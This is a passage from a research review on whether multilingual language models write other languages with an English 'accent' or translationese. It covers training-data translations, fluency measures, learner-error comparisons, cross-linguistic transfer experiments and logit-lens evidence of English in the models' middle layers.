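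Evidence from the web makes the first explanation doubtful. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) searched for sentences that also appear online in another language. They found matches for 9.4 percent of English sentences, 17.5 percent of French sentences and a large share of sentences in languages with less text online. These counts include originals as well as translations, but sentences that existed in eight or more languages scored 6.2 points lower on an automatic measure of translation quality than those in only two, which suggests that machines had translated many of them. Such sentences were especially common in languages with little text online. The web pages date from 2017 to 2020, and developers may remove some of this material before training. Even so, a model's Pashto training text probably contains a larger share of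 translations than its German text.

The Pashto result may partly reflect a weaker classifier. The researchers took their original Pashto passages from Wikipedia, where volunteers may have translated some articles from English. A classifier trained on mislabeled translations would classify some translated-sounding text as original. The Pashto classifier labeled only 87.5 percent of human passages correctly, and it recognized 83 percent of Gemini's translations and 78 percent of Llama's. The Greek classifier recognized 100 percent of Gemini's and 92.2 percent of Llama's, so the Greek result is harder to dismiss.

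The classifier only measures whether a passage is more like original Greek or a human translation, and a weak model can make mistakes typical of neither. A lower rate therefore does not mean that the models write better Greek than German. The simple account could still be right about errors in general, but it does not predict which languages will sound most translated.

### What native readers noticed

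Native speakers judged 60 German and 60 Spanish sentences one at a time, without knowing where each came from. The German reader labeled 37.5 percent of Llama's sentences as translated and none of Gemini's. The Spanish reader labeled 28.6 percent of each model's sentences as translated.

Each of these percentages is based on only about seven sentences, because the 60 sentences in each language covered nine kinds of text. Two out of seven would give 28.6 percent, and with a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 71 percent. The readers were also authors of the study.

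The classifier also had about 2,000 tokens to work with, whereas the readers had one sentence, which is too little to show that a writer uses *auch* too rarely. The readers mostly pointed to unusual words or combinations of words, much as the translators in Belgium found English influence mainly in vocabulary and phrasing. Valentini and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences has removed the signs of translation that people notice most easily. If so, a German speaker might find nothing wrong with any single sentence by Gemini but still find a long text slightly foreign.

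### Measuring an "English accent" in French and Chinese

Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, also found that people had trouble judging naturalness from individual texts, and compared large collections instead. They chose 3,722 topics with articles in the English, French and Chinese editions of Wikipedia. Six open models described each topic in all three languages, and the researchers measured how far the descriptions differed from the Wikipedia text.

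For vocabulary, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word appears in two collections:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M), where D(P, M) = Σ P(w) log₂(P(w) / M(w))

P(w) is the share of word w in the human text, Q(w) is its share in the model's text, and M(w) is the average of the two. Suppose that people writing French choose *mais* ("but") 80 percent of the time and *cependant* ("however") 20 percent of the time, while a model uses each half the time. The divergence for these two words alone is 0.073, or 7.3 percent. Identical use would give 0, and texts with no words in common would give 100 percent.

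For sentence structure, a program first drew a tree of the grammatical links in each sentence and labeled every word as a noun, verb and so on. It then counted how many labels and small groups of linked labels two sentences had in common. The final measure combines three averages:

divergence = similarity among human sentences + similarity among model sentences − 2 × similarity between human and model sentences

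If the model's sentences resemble human sentences as much as human sentences resemble each other, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. The table gives both measures as percentages, and lower percentages mean more natural text. The first row compares human texts with other human texts.

| Writer | Words, English | Words, French | Words, Chinese | Structure, English | Structure, French | Structure, Chinese |
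|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23.1 | 24.3 | 25.9 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 23.3 | 28.7 | 39.0 | 13.6 | 12.7 | 17.3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 25.1 | 31.3 | 34.8 | 14.8 | 14.7 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.0 | 32.2 | 36.9 | 17.7 | 17.9 | 15.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.8 | 31.5 | 33.3 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 30.4 | 38.4 | 41.0 | 22.2 | 24.2 | 23.3 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 25.3 | 31.2 | 37.1 | 13.7 | 12.1 | 20.7 |

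In French, Mistral v0.3 had the most natural vocabulary and Llama 3.1 the most natural sentence structure. Llama 3.1 was best on both measures in Chinese, and Qwen 1.5 was worst in both languages. Guo and colleagues had expected Qwen to do well in Chinese because a Chinese company developed it. They suggest that machine-written training text may have made it less natural. They report that newer versions were consistently more natural, but Mistral Nemo did worse than the older Mistral v0.3 in both English and French.

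Every model's vocabulary was 3 to 8 points further from human writing in French than in English. In sentence structure, however, four of the six models, including Llama 3.1, were closer to human writing in French. The researchers caution against comparing structure scores across languages, but these scores don't show that the models do worse in French.

Distance from human French also does not show whether a model's French is closer to English, because text can be unnatural without resembling English. For Chinese, the researchers did check this and found that Llama 3.1's sentence structures were closer to human English than to human Chinese. For example, the sequence of pronoun, auxiliary and verb, as in "he was named", appeared 175 times in a sample of human English, 10 times in an equally large sample of human Chinese and 56 times in Llama's Chinese. The researchers selected this sequence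 to illustrate the accent, so the counts do not show how widespread the accent is. They saw a weaker effect of the same kind in French but give no figures for it.

### Can imitation explain it?

A model trained on many translations may learn to produce text that reads like a translation, even if its knowledge of English plays no direct part. The best evidence that this is possible comes from *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026). Kunz trained small models only on English text machine-translated from one of 24 other languages. The models had no training text in the original languages, so they could not have translated from them.

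Traces of the source languages still appeared in the models. A model trained on translations from one language was somewhat better at predicting translations from languages with similar grammar (for models trained on one gigabyte of text, the correlation between similarity and prediction error was about −0.23). Topics could explain part of this, since text from neighboring countries mentions many of the same people and places. The one-gigabyte models also did better on a test of English grammar if their source language was grammatically closer to English, with a correlation of 0.61. The best of them, trained on translations from Swedish, scored 74.4 percent, compared with 75.4 percent for a model trained on original English.

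In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) tested imitation with larger models (about 2 billion parameters) and in the more relevant direction, from English into other languages. They translated English web pages into 36 languages and trained models on the results. When they changed only the translation program, models trained on better translations wrote more fluent text, according to an automatic judge.

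The same team compared these models with ones trained on text originally written in the target language. In blind comparisons, people more often preferred the writing of the models trained on original text in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, but not in Bokmål, the more common written form of Norwegian. There were only 482 judgments, half of them for Swedish and just 20 for Spanish. The automatic judge's results showed no disadvantage for translated text. But models trained on original Norwegian were consistently better at completing idioms, where one would expect translations from English to fall short. The two kinds of training text came from different web pages, so translation may not be the only cause of these differences.

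English may still influence models directly. Valentini and colleagues cite research suggesting that models pass through English-like internal states while working in other languages. A Swedish test shows how English can affect a model's choice of words when English text is present. Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026), in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, collected 600 film subtitles, each with a literal machine translation and a more natural human one. For "Let's go", the literal version is *Låt oss gå* ("let us go") and the natural one is *Nu går vi* ("now we go").

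Given only a natural Swedish sentence and a literal translation from English, 16 models favored the natural one in 46 to 58 percent of cases. Imitation of translated text could explain why they chose the literal one about half the time. When the prompt also contained the English sentence and a request to translate it, they favored the natural one in 32 to 49 percent of cases. A model that formed something like an English sentence before writing Swedish might be drawn to literal wording in the same way, but the test does not show that models do this when the prompt contains no English.

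More training in Swedish seems to help. A version of Llama 3 8B with extra training in Scandinavian languages chose the natural sentence in 56.7 percent of cases, compared with 47.8 percent for the original. Either explanation would predict this improvement.

### Training models to write more naturally

Developers often teach models to answer questions using examples translated from English. This stage of training may be easier to change than the much larger body of web text that models also learn from. *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this stage in models that translate. Three professional translators checked 500 examples from a widely used training set. More than a fifth of the text sounded translated in 40.4 percent of the English-to-Chinese examples and 34.2 percent of the German-to-English ones.

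The researchers then had GPT-4 polish the translations in the training set and trained new models on the result. Translators ranked these models' output as more natural than the output of models trained on the original examples, with an average rank of 1.4 versus 2.3 for Chinese and 1.7 versus 2.3 for English. Having GPT-4 translate the examples from scratch helped much less, so the improvement did not come simply from using a stronger model.

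Polishing also works after training. When GPT-4 revised its own translations, the share with a substantial amount of translated-sounding text fell from 43 to 25 percent, so it could evidently produce more natural wording than it first used. These results concern translation, where the model works from a foreign sentence, and do not show how often free writing has the same problem. They do show that the problem also occurs in English. A model trained on the unpolished examples wrote that amplifiers "wait with an authenticity", a literal version of the German *warten mit einer Authentizität auf* ("offer authenticity").

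Guo and colleagues tried to reduce the English accent in free writing with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make the better of two answers more probable relative to the worse one. The better answers were Chinese texts written by people, and the worse ones were the same texts after a model had translated them into English and back. This roughly preserved the meaning but usually made the wording less natural.

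The gains were small and uneven. When Llama 3.1 answered questions, its divergence in sentence structure fell from 12.2 to 9.4, but its vocabulary hardly changed. When it wrote essays after training on pairs it had produced itself, its structure did not improve noticeably and its vocabulary became slightly less natural. Qwen 2 improved on every measure, by up to 1.5 points. Neither model lost accuracy on a Chinese knowledge test. The researchers could not try the method in French because they found only 958 suitable answers written by French speakers.

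In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) tested a way to train a Norwegian model without human-written answers. They started with a model that had already learned from a large amount of Norwegian text and trained two versions of it. One learned to reproduce answers machine-translated from English. The other wrote its own answers, which a second model graded, and training made the higher-graded ones more probable. Five native speakers compared the fluency of the two versions on 100 prompts. The version trained on its own answers won 67.5 percent of the comparisons, with ties counting as half a win.

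These two versions differed in their training method as well as in whether they learned from translations. A further experiment changed only a short early stage of training, which used 1,000 sample conversations. The final model scored 94.2 on an automatic measure of Norwegian fluency when these conversations were in English, and 91.0 when the same conversations were translated into Norwegian. Training on English harmed the model's Norwegian less than training on translated Norwegian, which favors imitation as an explanation, at least for this stage of training. Repeating the English conversations four times lowered the score to 92.8, so English text may also do some harm.

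Developers who have little original text can still use translations. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) reports that models trained first on machine translations and then on a limited amount of original text often did better than models trained only on original text, including on tests of grammar.

### An experiment to separate the two explanations

Valentini and colleagues propose comparing models whose training text is public. This would take fairly few resources, but existing models differ in size, languages and training method as well as in how many translations they learned from. Training four new models of the same size would give a clearer answer. All four would learn from the same amount of Spanish text, and two also from a large amount of English text.

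| Spanish training text | English training text | If the model's Spanish sounds translated |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | The measure is reacting to machine writing in general |
| Original | A large amount | English influences the model's Spanish directly |
| Translated into English and back | None | The model imitates translations |
| Translated into English and back | A large amount | Both causes are possible, and the other models show how much each contributes |

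Translating the Spanish text into English and back would keep the topics nearly the same, which would solve the main problem with the comparison by Idahl and colleagues. Kunz's experiments already suggest that the third model would sound translated. The second model is the most important, because nobody has yet tested a model that knows English well but has learned Spanish only from text originally written in Spanish.

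The four models could then continue speeches from opening sentences originally in Spanish. Researchers would apply the classifier to the results and give native speakers long passages mixed with human speeches. A fifth model, with German in place of English, would show whether the traces depend on the other language. If English causes them directly, the second model's Spanish should follow English patterns and the fifth model's should follow German ones.

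The hardest part would be finding enough text that was originally in Spanish. Parliamentary speeches by native speakers would be a start, but there are far too few of them to train a good model. For web text, Thompson and colleagues suggest removing sentences that also appear in many other languages.

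## Human learners compared with models that learn a second language

When researchers train a small model on one language and then on English, the first language helps or harms the model's English somewhat as it would a person's, and languages more similar to English help more. But the models need far more text than a person does, and nobody has shown that they go through the same stages or make the same kinds of error. Most of these experiments also use English as the second language, so they offer little direct evidence that English causes errors in Spanish, Dutch or French.

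### Fifty texts by English-speaking beginners

English speakers who are starting to learn Spanish often put Spanish words in an English order. In *La interferencia de la L1 inglés en la producción escrita de ELE*, Núñez Nogueroles and Ruiz-Cecilia (2022) collected such errors from 50 texts in which learners describe the region where they live. The texts come from CEDEL2, a learner corpus (a searchable collection of texts by language learners) that uses a placement test to establish each writer's level. Half of the writers were lower beginners and half upper beginners.

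| Type of error | Lower beginners | Upper beginners | Example | English pattern | Usual Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 54 | 103 | *Mi ciudad es no divertido* | "My city is not fun" | *no es divertida* |
| Vocabulary | 15 | 35 | *El clima es simpático* | "The weather is nice" | *es bueno* |
| Spelling | 6 | 8 | *differente* | "different" | *diferente* |
| Unneeded pronoun | 5 | 7 | *Me llamo Jami y yo vivo en Lafayette* | "and I live in" | *y vivo en* |
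| Total | 80 | 153 | | | |

Grammar makes up about two-thirds of these errors and vocabulary about a fifth. The researchers also sorted them by what went wrong in the sentence. The most common problem was a wrong choice of word or form (113 cases), followed by wrong order (61), additions (42), omissions (41) and missing links between phrases (10). The published totals of 167 errors for lower beginners and 333 for upper beginners add the two classifications together, so they count each error at least twice.

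Upper beginners made nearly twice as many errors of this kind as lower beginners. Núñez Nogueroles and Ruiz-Cecilia take this as a reason to teach the differences between the languages before the errors become habits. But they did not adjust for text length, and the upper beginners probably wrote more and attempted harder sentences.

The study does not show what share of the beginners' errors came from English, because the researchers looked only for errors that English might explain. They call these errors candidates that later studies would have to confirm, and they recommend also counting correct uses. If English speakers mention a body part 40 times and wrongly copy the English "my" 10 times, their error rate is 25 percent. Researchers could compare this with the rate for French speakers, whose language tends to use an article instead.

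Some learner errors are much stronger candidates for English interference than others. One student began with *La region vivo en hace frio*, which copies "the region I live in" word for word, although the essay question contained the correct *la región donde vives*. English lets speakers drop the linking word here, but Spanish, French, Dutch and German do not, so a learner is unlikely to produce this sentence by overextending a Spanish rule or by copying one of the other three languages. *Yo juego futbol* ("I play soccer") is a weaker candidate. The researchers correct it to *juego al fútbol*, but people in much of Latin America say *jugar fútbol*, and a student in the United States could have learned it from them.

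Language models do not seem to make many of these beginners' errors. One student wrote *Yo gusto Espana* ("I like Spain"), a pattern that most of the eight models in the Spanish exam study apparently avoided. The translators who read GPT-4's Dutch and French articles traced few grammar mistakes to English and found English influence mostly in words and phrases. GPT-4's errors in early 2024 were perhaps closer to those of an advanced learner who has mastered most of the grammar but still borrows expressions from their first language.

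### *Ser* and *estar* among speakers of other languages

An error that English speakers often make may be developmental and unrelated to English. One example is the misuse of the two Spanish verbs for "to be". VanPatten, a linguist who described the stages of learning them in 1985, explains that English speakers must divide the functions of one verb, "be", between two. That difference could cause interference, but learners do not acquire the verbs in an order that simply follows English. In the fullest version of his sequence, they begin by leaving the verb out, which English does not allow. They then use *ser* for almost everything. Later they add *estar*, first in forms such as *estoy comiendo* ("I am eating"), then for location and finally for conditions such as being tired.

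Learners generally master *estar* for the location of objects before *ser* for the location of events. Those who have mastered only the first will say *la conferencia está en el salón de actos*, an error the models also made in the Spanish exam.

Speakers of other languages also have trouble with Spanish *ser* and *estar*. Ahern, Amenós-Pons and Guijarro-Fuentes (2025), in *Internal and external interfaces*, tested 46 French speakers and 30 Portuguese speakers at intermediate and advanced levels of Spanish. French has one verb, *être*, for both, while Portuguese has its own *ser* and *estar*. Both groups were less consistent than native Spanish speakers, especially the French speakers. All three groups varied more when the choice depended on context as well as on grammar and meaning.

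According to *Copula choice in adjectival contstructions in Dutch L1 Spanish L2*, Dutch speakers learning Spanish noticed the difference in meaning between *ser* and *estar* (both "to be") but chose the wrong verb with some gradable adjectives (roughly, those that can follow "very"). German speakers often choose the wrong verb too.

A model that confuses *ser* with *estar* might be influenced by English, French, Dutch or German, or by no other language at all. A Portuguese-dominant model would be a useful comparison because Portuguese makes a similar distinction. If an English-dominant model with the same amount of Spanish training confused the verbs more often, its dominant language would probably be part of the cause. But a French-dominant model might do just as badly, so the comparison would not show that the error comes from English in particular.

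Finding the source of missing subjunctives in learners' Spanish requires comparing a different set of first languages. After "I don't think", French and Spanish normally use the subjunctive, while English and Dutch use the indicative. If French speakers omit the Spanish subjunctive as often as English speakers do, the error is probably developmental. If English and Dutch speakers omit it more often than French speakers, the first language matters, but English is not the only possible source.

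The 50 beginner texts cannot settle this because describing one's region seldom requires the subjunctive. A larger collection commissioned by the Instituto Cervantes would be more useful. It contains 3,878 texts by 1,423 learners whose first languages are Arabic, Mandarin, French, English, Portuguese and Russian.

### Fifteen first languages followed by English

Researchers can choose a model's first language, which they can't do with a person. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English and one of 15 other languages. These languages, ordered from most to least similar to English in grammar, were German, Spanish, French, Russian, Polish, Greek, Indonesian, Finnish, Vietnamese, Arabic, Thai, Hindi, Korean, Turkish and Japanese. They also trained a control on English alone for each language pair. They removed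 as many mixed-language sentences as they could, so that English phrases in Indonesian web pages, for example, would not give a model early exposure to English.

Every model trained for 64,000 steps. The researchers introduced English at the start or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 steps, and from then on the model trained on both languages. The table shows approximate amounts of text, calculated from the study's settings assuming equal shares of the two languages once English was introduced.

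| English introduced | First-language tokens | English tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 524 million | 524 million |
| After 16,000 steps | 655 million | 393 million |
| After 32,000 steps | 786 million | 262 million |
| After 48,000 steps | 918 million | 131 million |
| English-only control | None | 1,049 million |

The test was BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 English minimal pairs covering 67 types of contrast. Issam and colleagues measured helpful and harmful transfer separately:

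helpful transfer = pairs that only the bilingual model gets right / all pairs

harmful transfer = pairs that only the control gets right / all pairs

Suppose that two models judge the same 1,000 pairs, with these results:

| | Bilingual model right | Bilingual model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Control right | 740 | 60 |
| Control wrong | 60 | 140 |

The bilingual model gets 60 pairs right that the other model gets wrong, and 60 wrong that the other gets right, so each kind of transfer is 6 percent. Comparing the models' accuracy would show no effect of the first language, because both get 800 pairs right.

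Some of those changes may have nothing to do with the first language. Two English-only models with different random starting points would also disagree about some pairs. If they differed on 50 pairs in each direction, only about 10 of the 60 changes in each direction would need another explanation. Issam and colleagues report one random starting point for their models, so the size of this variation is unknown.

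The control was also trained on two to eight times as much English as the bilingual models, which probably explains some of their losses. In the extreme case, a model that had learned no language and guessed at random would show 38.5 percent harmful transfer and 11.5 percent helpful transfer against a control with 77 percent accuracy, about the average for the English-only models in one of the study's checks.

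Comparing the 15 languages avoids much of this problem, because models that were first trained on English at the same step saw the same amount of it. When English was present from the start, harmful transfer rose weakly with distance from English (a rank correlation of 0.37, which could be due to chance). When English was introduced after 48,000 steps, the correlation was 0.74. Languages less like English did more harm, especially when the model had trained on them for longer before English. This pattern is the study's best evidence for interference, and it resembles what happens in people.

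### Order, mixture and amount of exposure

Issam and colleagues also placed a translation of the correct sentence into the model's first language before each English pair. This made the influence of that language much easier to see. German, French and Spanish translations tended to help the model, while Japanese, Korean and Thai ones tended to harm it.

The study's totals imply that, averaged over the 15 languages, the translation increased helpful transfer by 6.9 percentage points when English was present from the start and by 7.6 points when English was introduced last. The increase in harmful transfer differed more between the two cases, at 7.6 and 10.6 points respectively. Some of this harm may come simply from putting foreign text before an English sentence. Unrelated sentences in the first language produced less helpful transfer and more harmful transfer than translations did.

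Models that start English later see more of the first language and less English, so these figures do not separate the two causes. To isolate the effect of order, the researchers trained new models on the same amounts of both languages but mixed them from the beginning. Both kinds of transfer fell, and harmful transfer fell more. Learning one language first therefore strengthens its influence, at least when the model has just read a sentence in it.

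Chatbot developers usually mix languages during training, with English having the largest share, so a chatbot is more like a child who grows up with one dominant language and several weaker ones than like a student who starts Spanish at fifteen. Experiments that train a model on one language before adding another may therefore overstate interference in chatbots. They better match models such as GEITje, which had its extra Dutch training at the end.

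Both designs use far more text than a human learner encounters. Even the models trained on English last received about 131 million tokens of it, or roughly 100 million words. Someone who read English for two hours a day at 150 words a minute would need about 15 years to read that much. Issam and colleagues chose this scale because models trained on as little text as people encounter often have poor grammar.

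### Real learner errors and artificial ones

If a model predicts English as a learner would, it should find real learner errors more probable than invented ones. *BLiSS 1.0* (Gao, Salhan and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 136,867 sets of three sentences, based on the writing of people learning English. In one set, the correct sentence is "There are a lot of benefits when we play sports". A Vietnamese speaker had written "when we play the sports", and a program moved the extra "the" to produce "when the we play sports". A model passes if it gives the learner's version a higher average probability per token than the artificial one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

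| Model | Training text | All learners | Learners who share the model's other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | French and English | 67.5% | 81.8% |
| B-GPT, in sequence | Spanish, then English | 66.1% | 74.3% |
| B-GPT, mixed | Spanish and English together | 66.4% | 77.1% |
| BBLM-FR | Speech to children in French and English | 60.4% | 79.3% |

The scores for all learners are weak evidence that the models resemble people. "When the we play sports" is a much worse sentence than "when we play the sports", so a model could choose the learner's version from knowledge of English grammar alone. A model trained entirely on learners' essays scored only 51.9 percent, although it had the most direct exposure to real learner errors.

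The higher scores in the last column are more interesting because they could mean that training a model on French makes French speakers' errors less surprising to it. But those errors might also be easier for any model to tell from the artificial ones. Gao and colleagues did not include a model trained only on native English, which would have shown whether this was the case. The published percentages are also consistent with samples of only 159 sentences for French and 140 for Spanish.

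Training order made almost no difference here. The two Spanish-English models differed by 0.4 percentage points overall and by about four sentences on the Spanish speakers' errors. This does not contradict the finding of Issam and colleagues, who measured the effect of order after showing the model a sentence in its first language. Without that sentence, training order may matter much less.

### A model that learned Japanese first

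In *Dango*, Matta, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, with 1.8 billion parameters, on Japanese before English. Their Japanese web text contained a lot of English, including whole articles with translations. They removed lines with more than four English words in a row, as well as other lines and documents with too much foreign text. This filtering removed about 30 percent of the documents.

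After training on 100 billion tokens of the remaining text, Dango chose the correct English sentence in about 65 percent of verb-agreement pairs. A model trained on the unfiltered Japanese text got 91.7 percent right. A supposedly monolingual model can therefore learn a good deal of English by accident. If a Spanish-only control has learned English this way, comparing it with a multilingual model will underestimate the influence of English. The risk is probably smaller for the Goldfish models, which saw far less text.

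Dango then learned English from 8,938 short lessons written by GPT-5.2. Each lesson explained an English word in Japanese and gave an example sentence with a translation. The lessons ran from beginner to near-native level, and the researchers trained a separate version of the model up to each level. The lessons resemble a school course more than web text does, but because the researchers imposed the levels, the experiment does not show that a model left to learn English would pass through the same stages as human learners.

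To compare Dango with people, the researchers had it translate Japanese sentences into English. An AI judge marked seven features of the translations, such as tense and verb agreement, and did the same for essays by Japanese learners. The table shows how far each model was from those learners on three measures, where 0 means an exact match.

| Model | How often it used each feature | How its errors were distributed | How high its error rates were |
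|---|---|---|---|
| Dango | 0.0104 | 0.0110 | 0.247 |
| Same training, unfiltered Japanese | 0.0176 | 0.0304 | 0.250 |
| llm-jp-3, trained on several languages | 0.0249 | 0.0487 | 0.698 |
| GPT-5.5, told to imitate a Japanese learner | 0.0084 | 0.0191 | 0.193 |

Dango was closer to Japanese learners than the other two trained models were, although filtering hardly changed the match in error rates. Under Jarvis's tests, a Japanese influence should also make the model more like Japanese learners than like the other groups. But the distribution of Dango's errors was slightly closer to that of Korean speakers (0.0094) than to that of Japanese learners, and its error rates were much closer to those of Korean (0.108) and Thai (0.127) speakers. Matta and colleagues attribute the Korean result to the similarity between Korean and Japanese. That similarity does not explain the Thai result, since Thai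 grammar is quite unlike Japanese grammar.

GPT-5.5 came about as close to Japanese learners simply by following instructions, so a close match does not show that a model's first language caused its errors. The seven features also leave out articles, which Japanese speakers are known to find difficult because Japanese has none. The researchers did notice wrong articles, wrong prepositions and overly literal translations of Japanese words in Dango's English, but they did not count these errors separately. These examples look more like human interference than the overall scores do.

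### How long people look at English words

A first language can also slow down second-language readers who make no errors. Issam, Winther and Frank (2026), in *Bilingual Language Models Capture Cross-Linguistic Influence in Second-Language Reading*, used eye-tracking recordings of people with 11 different first languages reading the same 12 English texts. For each first language, they trained five small models, 55 in total. Four were bilingual and started training on English at different times, and the fifth was an English-only control.

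The researchers used each model to calculate how unexpected each word was, then tested whether this predicted how long people looked at the word. The predictions also took account of the word's length, frequency and position. For a Portuguese speaker, the matched model was the one trained on Portuguese and English, and the mismatched models were trained on English and some other language. The table shows how often each kind of model significantly improved a prediction that already used the other kind.

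| Reading measure | Time recorded | Matched model | Mismatched model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fixation | First look at the word | 17.0% | 23.2% |
| Gaze duration | All looks before the eye first leaves the word | 55.0% | 30.4% |
| Go-past time | Time until the eye moves beyond the word, including rereading | 53.7% | 30.8% |
| Total fixation | All looks, including later returns | 77.3% | 64.3% |

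Matched models did better than mismatched ones on every measure except the first. A reader's first language seems to matter less for recognizing a word than for fitting it into the sentence, which is when people tend to go back and reread. The mismatched models also improved many predictions, so part of the bilingual models' benefit does not depend on the particular language. The gains were small.

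This experiment shows the clearest similarity between models and people, and it allows a rough comparison of the stages of learning. On the two measures that include rereading, the bilingual models' advantage over the English-only control was largest for readers who scored 65 to 80 percent on an English vocabulary test, and it fell toward zero for those who scored above 90 percent. The researchers suggest that beginners depend on simple cues such as word frequency, while advanced readers read more like native speakers.

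In the earlier study by Issam and colleagues, only the models' helpful transfer showed a similar rise and fall. As English training decreased, the average gain from a translation rose from 6.9 to 7.8 percentage points, then fell to 7.6. The increase in harmful transfer kept growing and was greatest in the models that had learned the least English. The two studies measured different things, so they do not prove that people and models learn differently. Nor do they justify treating a model with little English training as equivalent to a human beginner.

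### Experiments that start with English

English verbs have few endings and English word order is fairly fixed, so findings about English as a second language may not hold for Spanish, Dutch or French. Issam and colleagues also trained models in the opposite order, with English first. They tested the models on verb-agreement pairs from MultiBLiMP in ten other languages, including Spanish and French but not Dutch, and put an English translation before each pair.

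English both helped and harmed the models' choices, but the effects were smaller than when the models were tested on English. The English sentence did not do significantly more harm to models that had learned English first than to models that had learned it second. In tests of English, however, a dominant first language did significantly more harm.

These results do not support the idea that English does more harm because it is dominant, but they are far from ruling it out. The test covered only verb agreement, where English patterns rarely show. The researchers also combined all ten languages in one statistical test, which could hide an effect in Spanish or French alone.

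A more precise method keeps the first language the same and changes one thing in its training text. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree*, did this with verb agreement. In "the dogs near the gate bark", the verb agrees with "dogs" even though "gate" is closer. They trained some models on first-language text with sentences that show this rule and others on text without them. They then trained both groups on English text with such sentences removed, so the difference between the groups had to come from the first-language text.

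On artificial English test sentences, the revealing examples raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points when the first language was German, 1.0 when it was Russian and 0.5 when it was Japanese. Even the German group reached only 54.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Results on natural sentences were mixed, and the German group's accuracy fell by 2.5 points. The researchers kept the models' main layers fixed during English training, which would have limited how much the models could adapt.

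Transfer failed when the two languages shared no tokens, even when both were English and differed only in the numbers the researchers assigned to the tokens. Issam and colleagues similarly found that rewriting languages such as Greek and Japanese in Latin letters increased helpful transfer to English, while the increase in harmful transfer could have been due to chance. Spanish, Dutch and French already share an alphabet and many pieces of words with English, so English should influence them more easily than it influences Japanese.

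Yamaguchi and colleagues' method could also test for interference. Researchers could train two models on English, removing clauses such as "the region I live in" from one model's training text, and then train both on the same Spanish. If only the model that had seen those clauses favored *la región vivo en* over *la región donde vivo*, English would have caused the error.

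## Whether models work in English internally

Researchers can also look for English in the calculations a model makes between reading a prompt and choosing the next word. When English-dominant models write French or Dutch, their middle layers often favor the English equivalent of the next word. However, other measurements of the same layers show much less English, and the main studies do not test whether internal English causes errors in what a model writes.

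### The logit lens

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. The smallest version of Llama 2 has 32 layers and the largest has 80. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token in the text (8,192 numbers in the largest version), known as the token's hidden state. Each layer adds something to that list:

new state = old state + what the layer computes from this token and those before it

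Normally, only the final state produces a prediction. The model multiplies it by a large table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = e^(score of that token) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Every layer's state has the same length, so a researcher can apply this last operation to the state at any layer. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced this technique, called the logit lens, in 2020. It shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

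Suppose a model is translating the French *fleur* ("flower") into Chinese, where the answer is *huā*. At a middle layer, the English "flower" might have a score of 8 and *huā* a score of 6. If these were the only two tokens, "flower" would have a probability of 88 percent. By the last layer, the scores might be 5 and 10, which would give *huā* a probability of 99 percent. These scores are invented, but researchers found the same shift from English to the target language in Llama 2.

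### English in the middle layers of Llama 2

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 three simple tasks: translating a word after seeing four examples, repeating a word, and filling the gap in a sentence such as "A '___' is used to play sports like soccer and basketball". They chose words that clearly belonged to one language. Chinese worked best, because they found 139 single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations. They also used German, French and Russian, leaving out words that began with the same token as their English equivalents.

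The table shows what happened in the largest model when it translated into Chinese. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and a random guess among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would have an uncertainty of about 15 bits.

| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | More probable version of the word |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

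The gap-filling task gave similar results. Repeating a word requires no translation, yet in most languages the probability of the English word still rose first, but less clearly. In Chinese, the probability of the correct word rose together with that of the English word or even faster. Wendler and colleagues think this may be because all the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55 percent of the French words, 43 percent of the German and 13 percent of the Russian. If so, part of the English stage comes from the model's list of tokens, which favors English, and a model with more French tokens might show less of it.

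### Which words pass through English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, studied whole sentences instead of single words. They had four newer models continue 720 prompts in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For each word a model wrote, GPT-4o checked whether an English translation or close synonym appeared among the words decoded from the model's layers. The researchers verified 100 of these judgments by hand.

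One prompt was *Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'* ("The boat sailed smoothly on the"). Llama 3.1 continued with *eau au calme du lac* and then began a sentence about the sun. The middle layers showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model produced *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. They showed no English equivalents for the small words *du* and *le*.

The French in this example is slightly odd, since a French writer would more likely write *l'eau calme du lac* ("the calm water of the lake"). English does not explain this, because the English phrase has nothing matching the extra *au*. In this sentence at least, three English words in the middle layers did not lead to an English-looking error.

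More generally, nouns and verbs often had an English stage, while Llama and Aya 23, a model trained on 23 languages, seldom showed one for prepositions, articles or conjunctions. The table gives the share of all words that had an English stage in two of the models.

| Model | French | German | Dutch | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 63% | 71% | 69% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 58% | 51% | 55% |

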